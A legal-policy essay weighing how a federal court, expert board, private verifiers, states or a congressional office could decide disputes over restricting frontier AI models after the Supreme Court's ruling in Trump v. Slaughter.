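Recent AI litigation suggests that judges would disagree. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. On 26 March, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, accepting the company's argument that the government was retaliating for its public criticism. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different law.

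### Who would explain the technology to the judge?

The steel case also shows a problem with having judges settle technical disputes. The government's chief economic adviser swore that reopening selected mills was impracticable, the union's economist swore that it wasn't, and the judge ruled the day after the government filed, without hearing live witnesses. Frankfurter and Harlan thought the judge could reasonably prefer the officials' view. A judge who can't evaluate a technical dispute will tend to side with the officials.

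Federal judges already have several ways to get help:

- **Technical adviser.** The judge hires someone to explain the subject privately. This is quick, but the parties can't cross-examine the adviser, who may end up shaping the decision without either side knowing how.
- **Court-appointed expert.** The expert investigates, reports and testifies, and both sides can ask questions.
- **Special master.** The master hears evidence and recommends findings. If a party objects, the judge normally has to look at the disputed facts afresh.

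For a frontier model, the court-appointed expert is probably the best choice, because much of the argument would be about repeatable tests, such as Anthropic's tests of the jailbreak in June. CAISI couldn't fill this role because it works for the department bringing the case.

The main worry is delay. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge in charge of thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four scientists to assess whether the implants caused disease. The panel reported in late 1998 that it had found no good evidence that they did. An AI court would need experts under contract before any dispute began, with computing power, access to models and security clearances. It would also have to pay them well, because most qualified candidates either work for a developer or might want to.

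Congress could go further and create a dedicated bench. The Chief Justice could assign sitting judges to it for several years, as with the Special Division and the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. The judges would keep life tenure and could return to their old courts afterwards, and no President could fill the bench with his own choices all at once. A dedicated bench would also stop the government from choosing a friendly district to file in. But the Chief Justice would have a lot of influence, and judges on short assignments would leave just as they had learned the subject.

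A President could also appoint computer scientists, since the Constitution doesn't require federal judges to be lawyers. But their knowledge of AI may be out of date in three years, which makes a life appointment awkward.

### Two specialised courts that already have life tenure

The Court of International Trade hears disputes over tariffs and other import measures. The Federal Circuit hears appeals from that court and the Court of Federal Claims, along with nearly all patent appeals.

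| | Court of International Trade | Federal Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nine judges with life tenure, no more than five from one party | Twelve judges with life tenure and no party limit |
| Technical competence | Judges know trade law, and many practised it. They need no training in economics | Some judges and many of their clerks have science or engineering degrees, but judges need none |
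| Transparency | Public hearings and opinions. Opposing lawyers can see confidential business data under a protective order | Public arguments and opinions, though it decides some appeals without giving reasons |
| Judicial review | The Federal Circuit, then the Supreme Court | Only the Supreme Court, which takes few cases |

The trade court's life-tenured judges have recently shown their independence. On 28 May 2025, about six weeks after a group of small importers sued, a three-judge panel that included one of President Trump's appointees ruled unanimously that he had no power to impose sweeping tariffs under an emergency statute. But life tenure did not bring the importers quick relief. The Federal Circuit suspended the ruling the next day, and the government went on collecting the tariffs for almost nine months, until the Supreme Court also ruled against them in February 2026.

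It is harder to establish whether specialised judges decide technical cases better, because researchers rarely have a correct answer to compare a judgment with. In *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008), David Schwartz studied how trial judges interpret patents, an issue on which the Federal Circuit often reversed them, and found no evidence that they improved with experience. He counted agreement with the Federal Circuit as success, which is an imperfect measure because a judge could be right and still be reversed. The result still gives some reason to doubt that judges would become good at AI cases simply by hearing several of them.

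Specialist judges can also develop habits that generalists find strange. The Federal Circuit used to issue injunctions against patent infringers almost automatically, and it applied a rigid test for whether an invention was too obvious to patent. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the first practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) and the second in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). A court that heard only requests to restrict AI models might similarly come to see restriction as normal.

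A dedicated AI court might also drift towards industry. Congress set up a Commerce Court in 1910 to review federal regulation of railways, and critics soon accused it of favouring the railway companies. In January 1913 the Senate removed one of its judges, Robert Archbald, for improper dealings with companies that had business before the court. Congress abolished the court that October and sent its cases back to ordinary district judges. Life tenure does not prevent industry influence, so an AI court would need the same limits on shareholdings and later jobs as any other tribunal.

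Frontier AI probably doesn't produce enough contested cases to occupy a full-time court. A small group of assigned judges with a permanent technical staff would keep most of the benefit of specialisation.

### Competence, and who brings the cases

Judges regularly make predictions, although some critics would still say they can't predict risk, however many experts they have. In merger cases they decide whether a deal is likely to weaken competition years later, and in bail decisions they estimate whether a defendant will flee. Their predictions are imperfect, but an expert board's would be too. Judges should not choose how much risk the country accepts, which is the stronger objection, but under the court-order design Congress or the Secretary would make that choice by setting the threshold.

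The President's officials would still choose which cases to bring, as with any form of split enforcement, and the design doesn't solve that problem well. *Morrison* suggested a remedy, a court-appointed lawyer who could act when the Justice Department had a conflict of interest. But under *Slaughter*, the power to sue for the government "may not be cleaved off from the Executive Branch", so such a lawyer would now probably have to be removable at will. Congress can still make inaction visible, for example by requiring the Secretary to report every model that crossed a threshold and explain why the government didn't file.

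Officials could also avoid the court by using other powers. If Congress created an AI court but left the "is informed" letter available, a Secretary in a hurry would send the letter instead of going to court. To prevent this, the statute would have to make a court order the only way to take a model away from users inside the United States, and say how far export controls may still reach when the user is a foreign national.

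## Can procedure protect a board whose members the President can fire?

Congress may still prefer a board of AI experts to a court, even though the President could probably dismiss the experts at will. Congress would keep control over the board's procedures, such as who may talk to members about a case, how many votes a ruling needs, and what happens if the board never reaches one. These rules can't keep a member in office, but some can make a dismissal much less useful to the President.

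### What Myers left alone

In *Myers*, the 1926 case about the Portland postmaster, Chief Justice Taft wrote that when an executive official decides a matter affecting individuals after a hearing, the President can't "properly influence or control" the decision in a particular case. Once the official has ruled, however, the President may treat the ruling as a sign of poor judgment and dismiss the official for it. Under this reasoning, the President couldn't properly order a member of an AI board to vote against Anthropic, but he could fire the member for the vote afterward.

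Dismissing a member doesn't undo the ruling, so the developer keeps its win. But the remaining members will know they could be next, the threat Justice Frankfurter compared to the sword of Damocles in *Wiener*. The protection is therefore strongest for the first ruling the President dislikes and weakens with each dismissal.

*Slaughter* confirms that the President may fire members but doesn't settle whether he may pressure them beforehand. In his opinion for the Supreme Court, Roberts limited the decision to removal, and the phrase he quoted from *Myers*, "general administrative control", comes from the same page as Taft's reservation. But Roberts also classed in-house adjudication as executive power, so government lawyers can now ask why the President may not direct the use of a power that belongs to him. The best answer is that the limit on presidential influence protects the party. A developer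 has a due process right to a decision based on evidence it had a chance to answer, whoever employs the person deciding.

That answer suits some boards better than others. In December 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals in Washington (2025) distinguished officials who apply settled law to facts, as the War Claims Commission did, from those who make policy by deciding cases. It placed the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) among the policymakers, noting that the NLRB had recently overruled itself for the fifth time on a single question. A President has a stronger claim to influence that kind of policymaking than to influence a finding about whether a filter blocks an attack.

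### Rules about who sits

Fixed terms protect the board least, because without removal protection the President can still fire members before their terms end. Congress also has to choose whether members whose terms expire leave at once or stay until a successor arrives. If they leave at once, seats go empty. If they stay, the President can keep a member in place for months while remaining free to remove them at any time.

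Senate confirmation is a stronger protection, because a President who fires a member still needs the Senate's consent to the replacement. It helps little when the President's party controls the Senate, and even less if he can fill the seat with an acting member. The general law on acting officials excludes boards that run independent agencies. If Congress placed the tribunal inside a department, it would have to write the same exclusion into the tribunal's statute.

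Congress can also require expertise. In *Myers*, Taft accepted that it may set reasonable qualifications for an office, provided they aren't so narrow that Congress is in effect choosing the person. A statute could require three of five members to have built or tested large models. The rule would also apply to replacements, so a President looking for loyalists would have fewer candidates to choose from. But developers hire from the same group, and a good publication record isn't evidence that someone will stand up to the White House.

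A President can easily evade a party-balance rule by leaving the other party's seats empty, as happened with the FTC's Democratic seats, unless the board can't act while those seats are empty. He can also nominate independents, or members of the other party who agree with him.

### Quorums, and the two boards that lost theirs

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a board can act. The Congressional Research Service counts quorum rules among the tools that *Slaughter* left to Congress, since the Senate can hold up a board's work by declining to confirm its members. Courts enforce these rules. The NLRB's two remaining members decided almost 600 cases over more than two years, ending in 2010, when the Supreme Court held in *New Process Steel* that the statute required three members.

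Quorum rules did not stop President Trump from firing board members in early 2025, and the firings helped leave two boards without a quorum. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Emergency Motion on President's Removal Power* (2025) describes how he dismissed members of several boards within weeks of taking office, before their terms ended. On 27 January he fired Gwynne Wilcox from the NLRB, leaving two members where the law requires three. On 10 February he fired Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which has three seats and needs two members to act. Another MSPB member retired at the end of that month, leaving only one.

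Court rulings then repeatedly restored and removed both boards' quorums. District judges had put Wilcox and Harris back in office by early March. An appeals panel suspended those orders on 28 March, the full appeals court revived them on 7 April, and Roberts suspended them again two days later. The Congressional Research Service notes that on 22 May the Supreme Court kept both officials out of office while their lawsuits continued. The appeals court ruled for the President in December.

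The MSPB regained a quorum in October 2025, when it got its second member, about six months after losing it. Trump did not send two nominations for the NLRB to the Senate until July, and another term then expired, leaving that board with one member. It regained its quorum in December, when the Senate confirmed both nominees.

The NLRB's regional offices kept investigating complaints and running union elections, and the MSPB's administrative judges kept hearing federal workers' appeals, which were far more numerous than usual because of that year's mass dismissals. But without a quorum, neither board could decide appeals from its judges' rulings. An employer that lost before an NLRB judge could therefore delay a final decision by appealing. The MSPB had also lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 undecided cases had piled up by the end.

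A quorum rule stops a President from reducing a board to a small group of loyalists, but it also lets him stop the board from deciding cases by firing enough members to break the quorum. Whether he wants to do that depends on who benefits when a case goes undecided.

### Four votes out of five

A supermajority rule works on the same principle. Suppose a five-member board has three members from the President's party and two from the other. If Commerce restricts a model and one member from the President's party joins the two opposition members in finding the restriction unjustified, the board overturns it by three votes to two.

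Suppose the President fires the two opposition members before the vote. If the board needs a quorum of three and a simple majority, the remaining members uphold the restriction by two to one, reversing the result the full board would have reached.

If the statute requires four votes to uphold a restriction, the restriction fails both before and after the dismissals, because only two members support it each time. Even three members loyal to the President couldn't uphold it. To get a fourth vote, the President would need someone from outside his party, because of the balance rule, and the Senate would have to confirm that person. The statute has to fix the number at four, however many seats are empty. If it required four-fifths of the members *in office*, three remaining members could uphold a restriction by voting together.

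The drawback is that two members can block a restriction the country needs. We can roughly estimate how often this would happen by assuming that each member judges a case correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule for upholding a restriction | Chance a justified restriction survives | Chance an unjustified one survives |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes, five members sitting | 94% | 6% |
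| Four votes, five members sitting | 74% | 0.7% |
| Four votes, four members sitting | 41% | 0.2% |

Real members would see the same evidence and talk to each other, so they would tend to make the same errors, and the gaps would be smaller. The bottom row is still worrying, because one ordinary vacancy makes every remaining member's vote essential. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes from six members and may have no more than three from one party, is well known for deadlock.

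The voting rule also needs a default outcome for when the board misses a deadline or can't muster the votes. If an undecided restriction stays in force, a President who wants to keep it can do so by firing two members. If it lapses after, say, 30 days, firing them gains him nothing. A President who wants the model back on sale has no reason to fire anyone, since Commerce can withdraw its order. Congress would also have to stop Commerce from reissuing a lapsed restriction on the same evidence.

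But if restrictions lapse whenever the board can't decide, developers benefit from empty seats. A Senate majority that disliked AI regulation could disable every restriction by refusing to confirm two nominees. A better default might send any undecided case to a federal judge under the court-order design. Neither side would then win just because seats were vacant, though the judge would know less about models than the board, and a President who preferred judges could get them by emptying the board.

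### A closed record

Voting rules can't help if members vote as the White House tells them. The usual defence is a closed record, which limits members to evidence that both sides have seen. The leading case on whether this rule binds the President is the Ninth Circuit's *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993).

The Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", consists mostly of very senior officials and can exempt a federal project from the Endangered Species Act. In May 1992 it exempted 13 timber sales in western Oregon with five of its seven votes, the minimum required. Two news agencies, citing anonymous officials, had reported that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote yes. A lawyer for the environmental groups swore that, according to sources inside the administration, the pressure may have changed at least one vote. The government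 neither admitted nor denied the contacts, and argued that they would be lawful anyway.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, forbids the people deciding a formal case from communicating privately about its merits with any "interested person outside the agency". A case is formal when a statute requires the agency to decide it on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. The government argued that the President is not an interested person because he has no more interest in a case than the general public has. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the President has an interest in every case as head of the executive branch, and that no one's private communication is more likely to influence the outcome than his.

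The government also argued that the President isn't "outside" a committee of his own subordinates. The judges rejected this argument, citing *Accardi* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General couldn't dictate a decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals while regulations gave that decision to the Board, even though he appointed its members and could dismiss them at will. They also rejected the constitutional objection, quoting Taft's reservation in *Myers* and finding that the ban barely interfered with the President's legitimate powers.

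The case is useful to an AI board because most Committee members had no job protection, so the ruling doesn't depend on it. The judges relied partly on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court has now overruled, but the statute, *Accardi* and *Myers* would still support the same result. The decision binds only courts in the western states, though these include California, where most of the big US developers are based. Congress could strengthen the protection against outside pressure by writing the formal-hearing requirement into the AI statute and naming the President and his staff among those who may not contact members.

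The ban doesn't cover general rules made by less formal procedures. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the appeals court in Washington accepted White House involvement in an environmental regulation. The President could therefore press the Commerce Secretary on where to set a danger threshold, which is a policy choice, but would have to stay away from the board while it decided whether a particular model had crossed that threshold.

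The main difficulty is detecting forbidden messages. The environmental groups knew about the alleged meetings only because officials talked. The judges refused to let the groups question White House staff directly and instead ordered a hearing before an administrative law judge to find out who had said what. The Act requires a member who receives a forbidden message to put it on the public record, but a member whose job depends on the sender has a reason not to.

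A board also needs distance from the officials who bring its cases. *Restricted Communications at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Frye 2014) covers both limits on contact with outsiders and limits on contact between an agency's investigators and its deciders. Under similar limits, CAISI could testify to an AI board about its tests but couldn't brief the members privately.

Published reasons support a closed record, because courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time. If the President fires a member over a ruling, the public can read the ruling and judge it, and the replacement has to explain any change of course. Published reasons offer less protection when someone else chooses the result and the board writes a well-drafted opinion to justify it.

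None of this helps if Congress also creates a political override. The God Squad used such an override in 2026 to exempt oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge then dismissed as moot a lawsuit over the government's 2025 scientific analysis (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

### Executive Order 14215

A ban on private contacts doesn't stop the President from giving instructions in public. Trump issued Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), on 18 February 2025. Section 7 treats the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General as "controlling" for all executive branch employees in their official work.

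In the June dispute, Anthropic mainly argued that other public models, including much weaker ones, could do what Fable 5 had done. Suppose a statute allowed officials to restrict any model that gives attackers "substantial" help. Whether help counts as substantial when attackers can get it elsewhere is partly a question about what the statute means. If the Attorney General published an opinion that it does count, a board that followed the opinion would have to reject Anthropic's main argument before hearing any evidence.

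The board could use the order's own terms to resist it. Section 8 preserves the authority that a statute gives to an agency and requires officials to carry out the order consistently with the law. Section 7 forbids employees to present a contrary reading "as the position of the United States", a phrase that fits government lawyers better than a panel deciding between the government and a company. But the sentence about controlling opinions has no such limit. *Accardi* supports the board, and the energy regulator FERC took a similar position in 2025. Jenner & Block's *Recent Executive Actions on Agency Independence* reports FERC's view that it must still obey the ban on private contacts once a case has begun. Even so, the President can fire a member who defies the Attorney General, even if that member has read the law correctly.

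The practical defence is to leave the board few legal questions to decide, because Section 7 covers interpretations of law, not findings of fact. If Congress or the Secretary defines the threshold precisely, for instance by comparison with models already on sale, disputes will be about test results. A developer can also appeal, and the appeals court is free to disagree with the Attorney General's reading of the law.

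The President could also control the board through its funding. Section 5 tells the White House budget director to adjust independent agencies' spending to suit the President's priorities and, where the law allows, to forbid spending on particular activities. The director could therefore stop paying for the board's tests without any member being fired. To prevent this, Congress would have to set aside money for testing and require the administration to release it.

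### Would lower-ranking officials be safer?

In 1886 and 1988, the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* did not expressly address them. Congress might therefore try to protect the tribunal's members by making them inferior officers, but they would then need a superior to supervise them.

In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), Justice Scalia held for the Supreme Court that civilian judges on the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court were inferior officers because Senate-confirmed officials directed and supervised their work. The Judge Advocate General, a senior military lawyer, could remove a judge from the court without giving a reason but could not use the threat of removal, or any other means, to influence a case. This arrangement is very close to Taft's distinction in practice. But a higher military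 court could also reverse the judges' decisions.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's administrative law judges are officers because they have permanent posts and wide discretion in running trials. Only the President, a court or the head of a department can therefore appoint them, but SEC staff had chosen the judge who fined Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, and barred him from the industry for life. Lucia got a new hearing before someone else. An AI board's technical examiners could be ordinary employees if they only gave advice, but if they ran hearings, a flaw in their appointment could undo their decisions.

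In *Arthrex*, the patent judges' case, the Supreme Court cured the defect in the judges' supervision by letting the Patent Office's Senate-confirmed director review their rulings. Roberts disliked the indirect methods the director had for steering a case, such as choosing the panel, because they hid who was responsible. Under *Arthrex*, it is at least clear that the director is responsible for an override.

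A statutory requirement of independence does little by itself to protect a board, as *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) shows. A task force of 16 volunteer experts recommends preventive treatments, and most health insurers must cover the ones it rates highly. Congress had required the members to be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, held that they were inferior officers because the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. The task force therefore survived a constitutional challenge, but within two weeks of the decision Kennedy had called off its July meeting.

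An AI tribunal of inferior officers would be in a similar position. Congress could give the power of review to a Senate-confirmed chief of the tribunal instead of the Commerce Secretary, who would otherwise be judging his or her own order. But the President could dismiss the chief, so he would need to replace only one person to change the outcome, rather than several members of a five-member board with a four-vote rule.

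Administrative law judges, who preside over hearings across the government, are the largest group whose protection is now in doubt. An agency can remove one only if the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) finds good cause. In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it considered these layers of protection unconstitutional and would stop defending them. Jenner & Block pointed out that a less drastic remedy would be to end the MSPB members' protection and keep the judges'. The courts have since upheld the President's power to remove MSPB members, so in practice the judges now have one layer of protection instead of at least two. That strengthens the judges' legal case, but the President can now fire MSPB members over how they decide what counts as good cause.

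The case to watch is still the appeal by the fired immigration judges Jackler and Jaroch. In late October, Ricketts (2026) wrote in *Quick Take* that the argument was less than two months away. Ricketts, who wants the civil service to win, worried that *Rogoff v. Trump*, a less favourable case in the Ninth Circuit, might reach the Supreme Court first. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported that in early December a judge allowed another fired immigration judge's lawsuit to go ahead.

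If the fired judges win, the AI board's examiners would benefit more than its members. Congress could let examiners with removal protection run the tests, hear the witnesses and publish findings of fact, and could require members to give written reasons for rejecting any finding. A President could still replace the members, but the replacements would inherit a public record they hadn't written. *Arthrex* limits this arrangement, because the members, as the examiners' superiors, must keep the power to overrule them.

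## Could private auditors, the states or an arm of Congress decide instead?

A President can threaten to fire the members of a federal board because they exercise his executive power. Private companies, state officials and offices that only gather information for Congress don't exercise that power, so *Slaughter* doesn't require that he be able to fire them. A state can order a developer to withhold a model, but only within its own borders. A private auditor or congressional office can report its findings, but someone else has to make the binding federal decision.

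### The case for private verifiers

Supporters of third-party verifiers used to argue mainly that private firms can pay more than the government and change their methods faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, adds a political reason. Now that Congress can't create an independent AI commission, it must choose between an agency that answers to the President and a scheme in which private bodies do part of the work.

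Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, expects politicians to have less influence over a private verifier because they would deal with it only occasionally, for example when its licence came up for renewal. The government could also award verifiers long contracts and promise not to end them without a formal process, so that nobody could dismiss a verifier's leaders "by letter on a Friday evening", which is when Anthropic received the June order. Wilf-Townsend thinks people who want stricter regulation should also favour this. If a few AI companies become national champions, officials will be tempted to do them favours, and a verifier with a long contract has less reason to comply.

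Wilf-Townsend doesn't want verifiers to be completely independent, and expects the government to keep doing its own national security reviews. A badly designed private scheme could be worse than a good public agency. Credit rating agencies were private assessors, and their ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

Freedman makes a similar case in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, an article for the news site Transformer. He is not a neutral observer, since he heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification. He proposes that accredited private testers measure what models can do against thresholds set by Congress or by rule, and report to CAISI. Elected and accountable officials, not the testers, would decide which results justify a fine or a halt.

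This approach tries to keep the fact-finding independent, but not the final decision. Its weak point is accreditation. Freedman says that a tester that loses its independence should lose its accreditation, but doesn't say who would decide whether it had. If CAISI did, the Commerce Secretary, to whom CAISI's head answers, could threaten a tester's accreditation after an unwelcome result.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would hand more of the work to private regulators in what they call "regulatory markets". The government would set the required outcomes and license several of these regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy the services of one. Competition should push the regulators to find better and cheaper methods. It could also make them lenient, because the developers are their customers. The government's main defence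 would be the threat to withdraw a licence.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The best evidence on that danger comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions during three visits a year and reported to the state's pollution board. On paper, the scheme had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

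*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The gap suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the pollution board on an experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half the plants for a reformed system with four changes:

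- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was above it. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than at the others, and the dirtiest plants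 had made most of the reductions.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. AI differs in at least two ways that matter. First, there are only a handful of frontier developers and probably not many more competent testers, so even a random draw would keep bringing the same people together. Second, somebody else can check a pollution reading ten days later or repeat a test of whether a jailbreak works, but there is no similar check on an opinion about whether a company manages risk well.

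Still, the experiment is a strong argument against letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as they would in a regulatory market. Auditors in Gujarat could already lose their certificates before the reforms, and that threat plainly wasn't enough to keep them honest. An AI scheme could charge developers a fee, pay verifiers from the pooled fees, assign each model's verifier at random and have a second verifier repeat some of the tests.

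### How much power can Congress give a private body?

Even an honest verifier could not simply take over the tribunal's job. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of the miners, set hours and wages for other companies. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because those setting the rules could be competitors of those who had to obey them. In 1940 it upheld a revised coal law, under which industry boards proposed prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

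Courts still draw the line in roughly that place. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, an arrangement in which a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the justices reasoned that the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice. HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test* (2025) quotes the opinion's description of the company as "broadly subordinate" to the FCC.

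The hardest current case is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress authorised in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC oversight. At first, the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute. When people objected to the authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this put a private body above a public agency. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or change the authority's rules.

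On 11 June 2026, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit accepted the repaired rulemaking system but struck down the horseracing authority's enforcement powers. The authority could issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and go to court without asking the FTC first. The FTC could review a penalty afterwards, but the court considered that too late. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the authority "lacks the final say" over both rules and enforcement (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025)). As of July 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold and both disputes were heading for the Supreme Court.

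The authority had compared itself to FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors and cancel its registration. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped even FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the expulsion. The judges thought Alpine was likely to win its argument that a private body couldn't impose such a drastic penalty on its own.

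An order that takes a frontier model off the market is about as drastic for the developer, so a statute that let a verifier issue one before any government review would be at serious risk of being struck down. It would be safer to have the verifier recommend a restriction and an official decide whether to impose it. Under *Slaughter*, the President must be able to remove that official at will. Congress can therefore probably give a private body either independence or binding power over developers, but not both.

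Congress can't easily avoid the removal problem by having the government run the verifier. The trial judge found that the horseracing authority is private, pointing out that the government neither created it nor appoints its directors, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that it is private. If the President or a Cabinet secretary appointed a verifier's directors and they used government power, courts might treat them as federal officers, who would face the same removal problem as any AI commission.

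### A state tribunal

Article II governs only the federal executive, so a state legislature could create an AI tribunal whose members the governor may dismiss only for cause. The limits on non-Article III courts wouldn't apply either, nor would the Seventh Amendment right to a jury that complicates federal fines. But state constitutions have their own rules. In 2016, North Carolina's highest court ruled for the governor when the legislature appointed most members of three commissions and limited the governor's power to remove them.

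No state seems to have set up such a tribunal for AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York already had similar laws without the audit requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether they have done so. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the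 other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer can hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The old system in Gujarat was similar and also had safeguards on paper.

The auditor mostly checks whether a company has kept its promises, not whether a particular model is safe. Developers must publish the audit report, with redactions. The Senate's text doesn't let anyone stop a release because of a bad audit. A developer can't operate in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mainly lists owners, addresses and contacts. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those penalties are small for the companies the Act covers.

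The Senate's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". That exception wouldn't have covered Anthropic's main defence in the Fable 5 dispute, that rival models could do the same thing. The definition also requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the reported jailbreak may never have come near that.

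Connecticut chose a voluntary scheme much closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five approved verifiers. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Developers who pass can use the verification as evidence when somebody sues them for injury or property damage of the kind it covers, unless they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required fix. They can't use it against the state. The verifiers have little protection from politics, since the consumer protection commissioner can withdraw approval whenever keeping a verifier in the pilot "would not be in the public interest".

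A state might be able to go further and ban a model. The Constitution limits how far a state may interfere with interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although nearly all the pork came from other states. A state that banned the sale of models that failed a published safety test, wherever their developers were based, would have a similar defence. Its defence would be weaker if it favoured local companies or tried to control releases elsewhere. State borders are also harder to enforce for AI services. A developer that couldn't tell which users were in Illinois might withdraw its model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June, and would then argue that one state was regulating the whole country.

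The larger danger to a state tribunal is the federal government. Congress can override state AI laws, and bills to do so are pending. State law also gives way when it conflicts with existing federal law, so a state tribunal could not have released Fable 5 from Lutnick's export order. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on interstate commerce grounds. Illinois legislators anticipated some of this by letting developers satisfy the Act by meeting equivalent federal standards, if any are adopted.

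States can influence developers across the country without formal authority over them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows California's and New York's definitions and thresholds, so a developer can meet most of the requirements with one set of documents. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). If those states agreed to recognise one tribunal's rulings, few developers could ignore it. That tribunal would still have no right to see federal intelligence about how attackers might use a model.

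### An office that works for Congress

Congress can also create a body for its own use. In the main precedent, *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Election Commission couldn't make rules, decide cases or bring lawsuits, because congressional leaders had appointed four of its six voting members and the Constitution doesn't let them appoint federal officers. The commission could still investigate and publish information, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees.

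The Supreme Court left open the option of an arm of Congress in *Slaughter*. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist" them on the President. He also quoted *Buckley*'s point that investigating and informing can be done merely to help Congress legislate. Six justices joined the first statement and five the second. An AI office that assists Congress in this way could therefore have members whom the President does not appoint and cannot remove.

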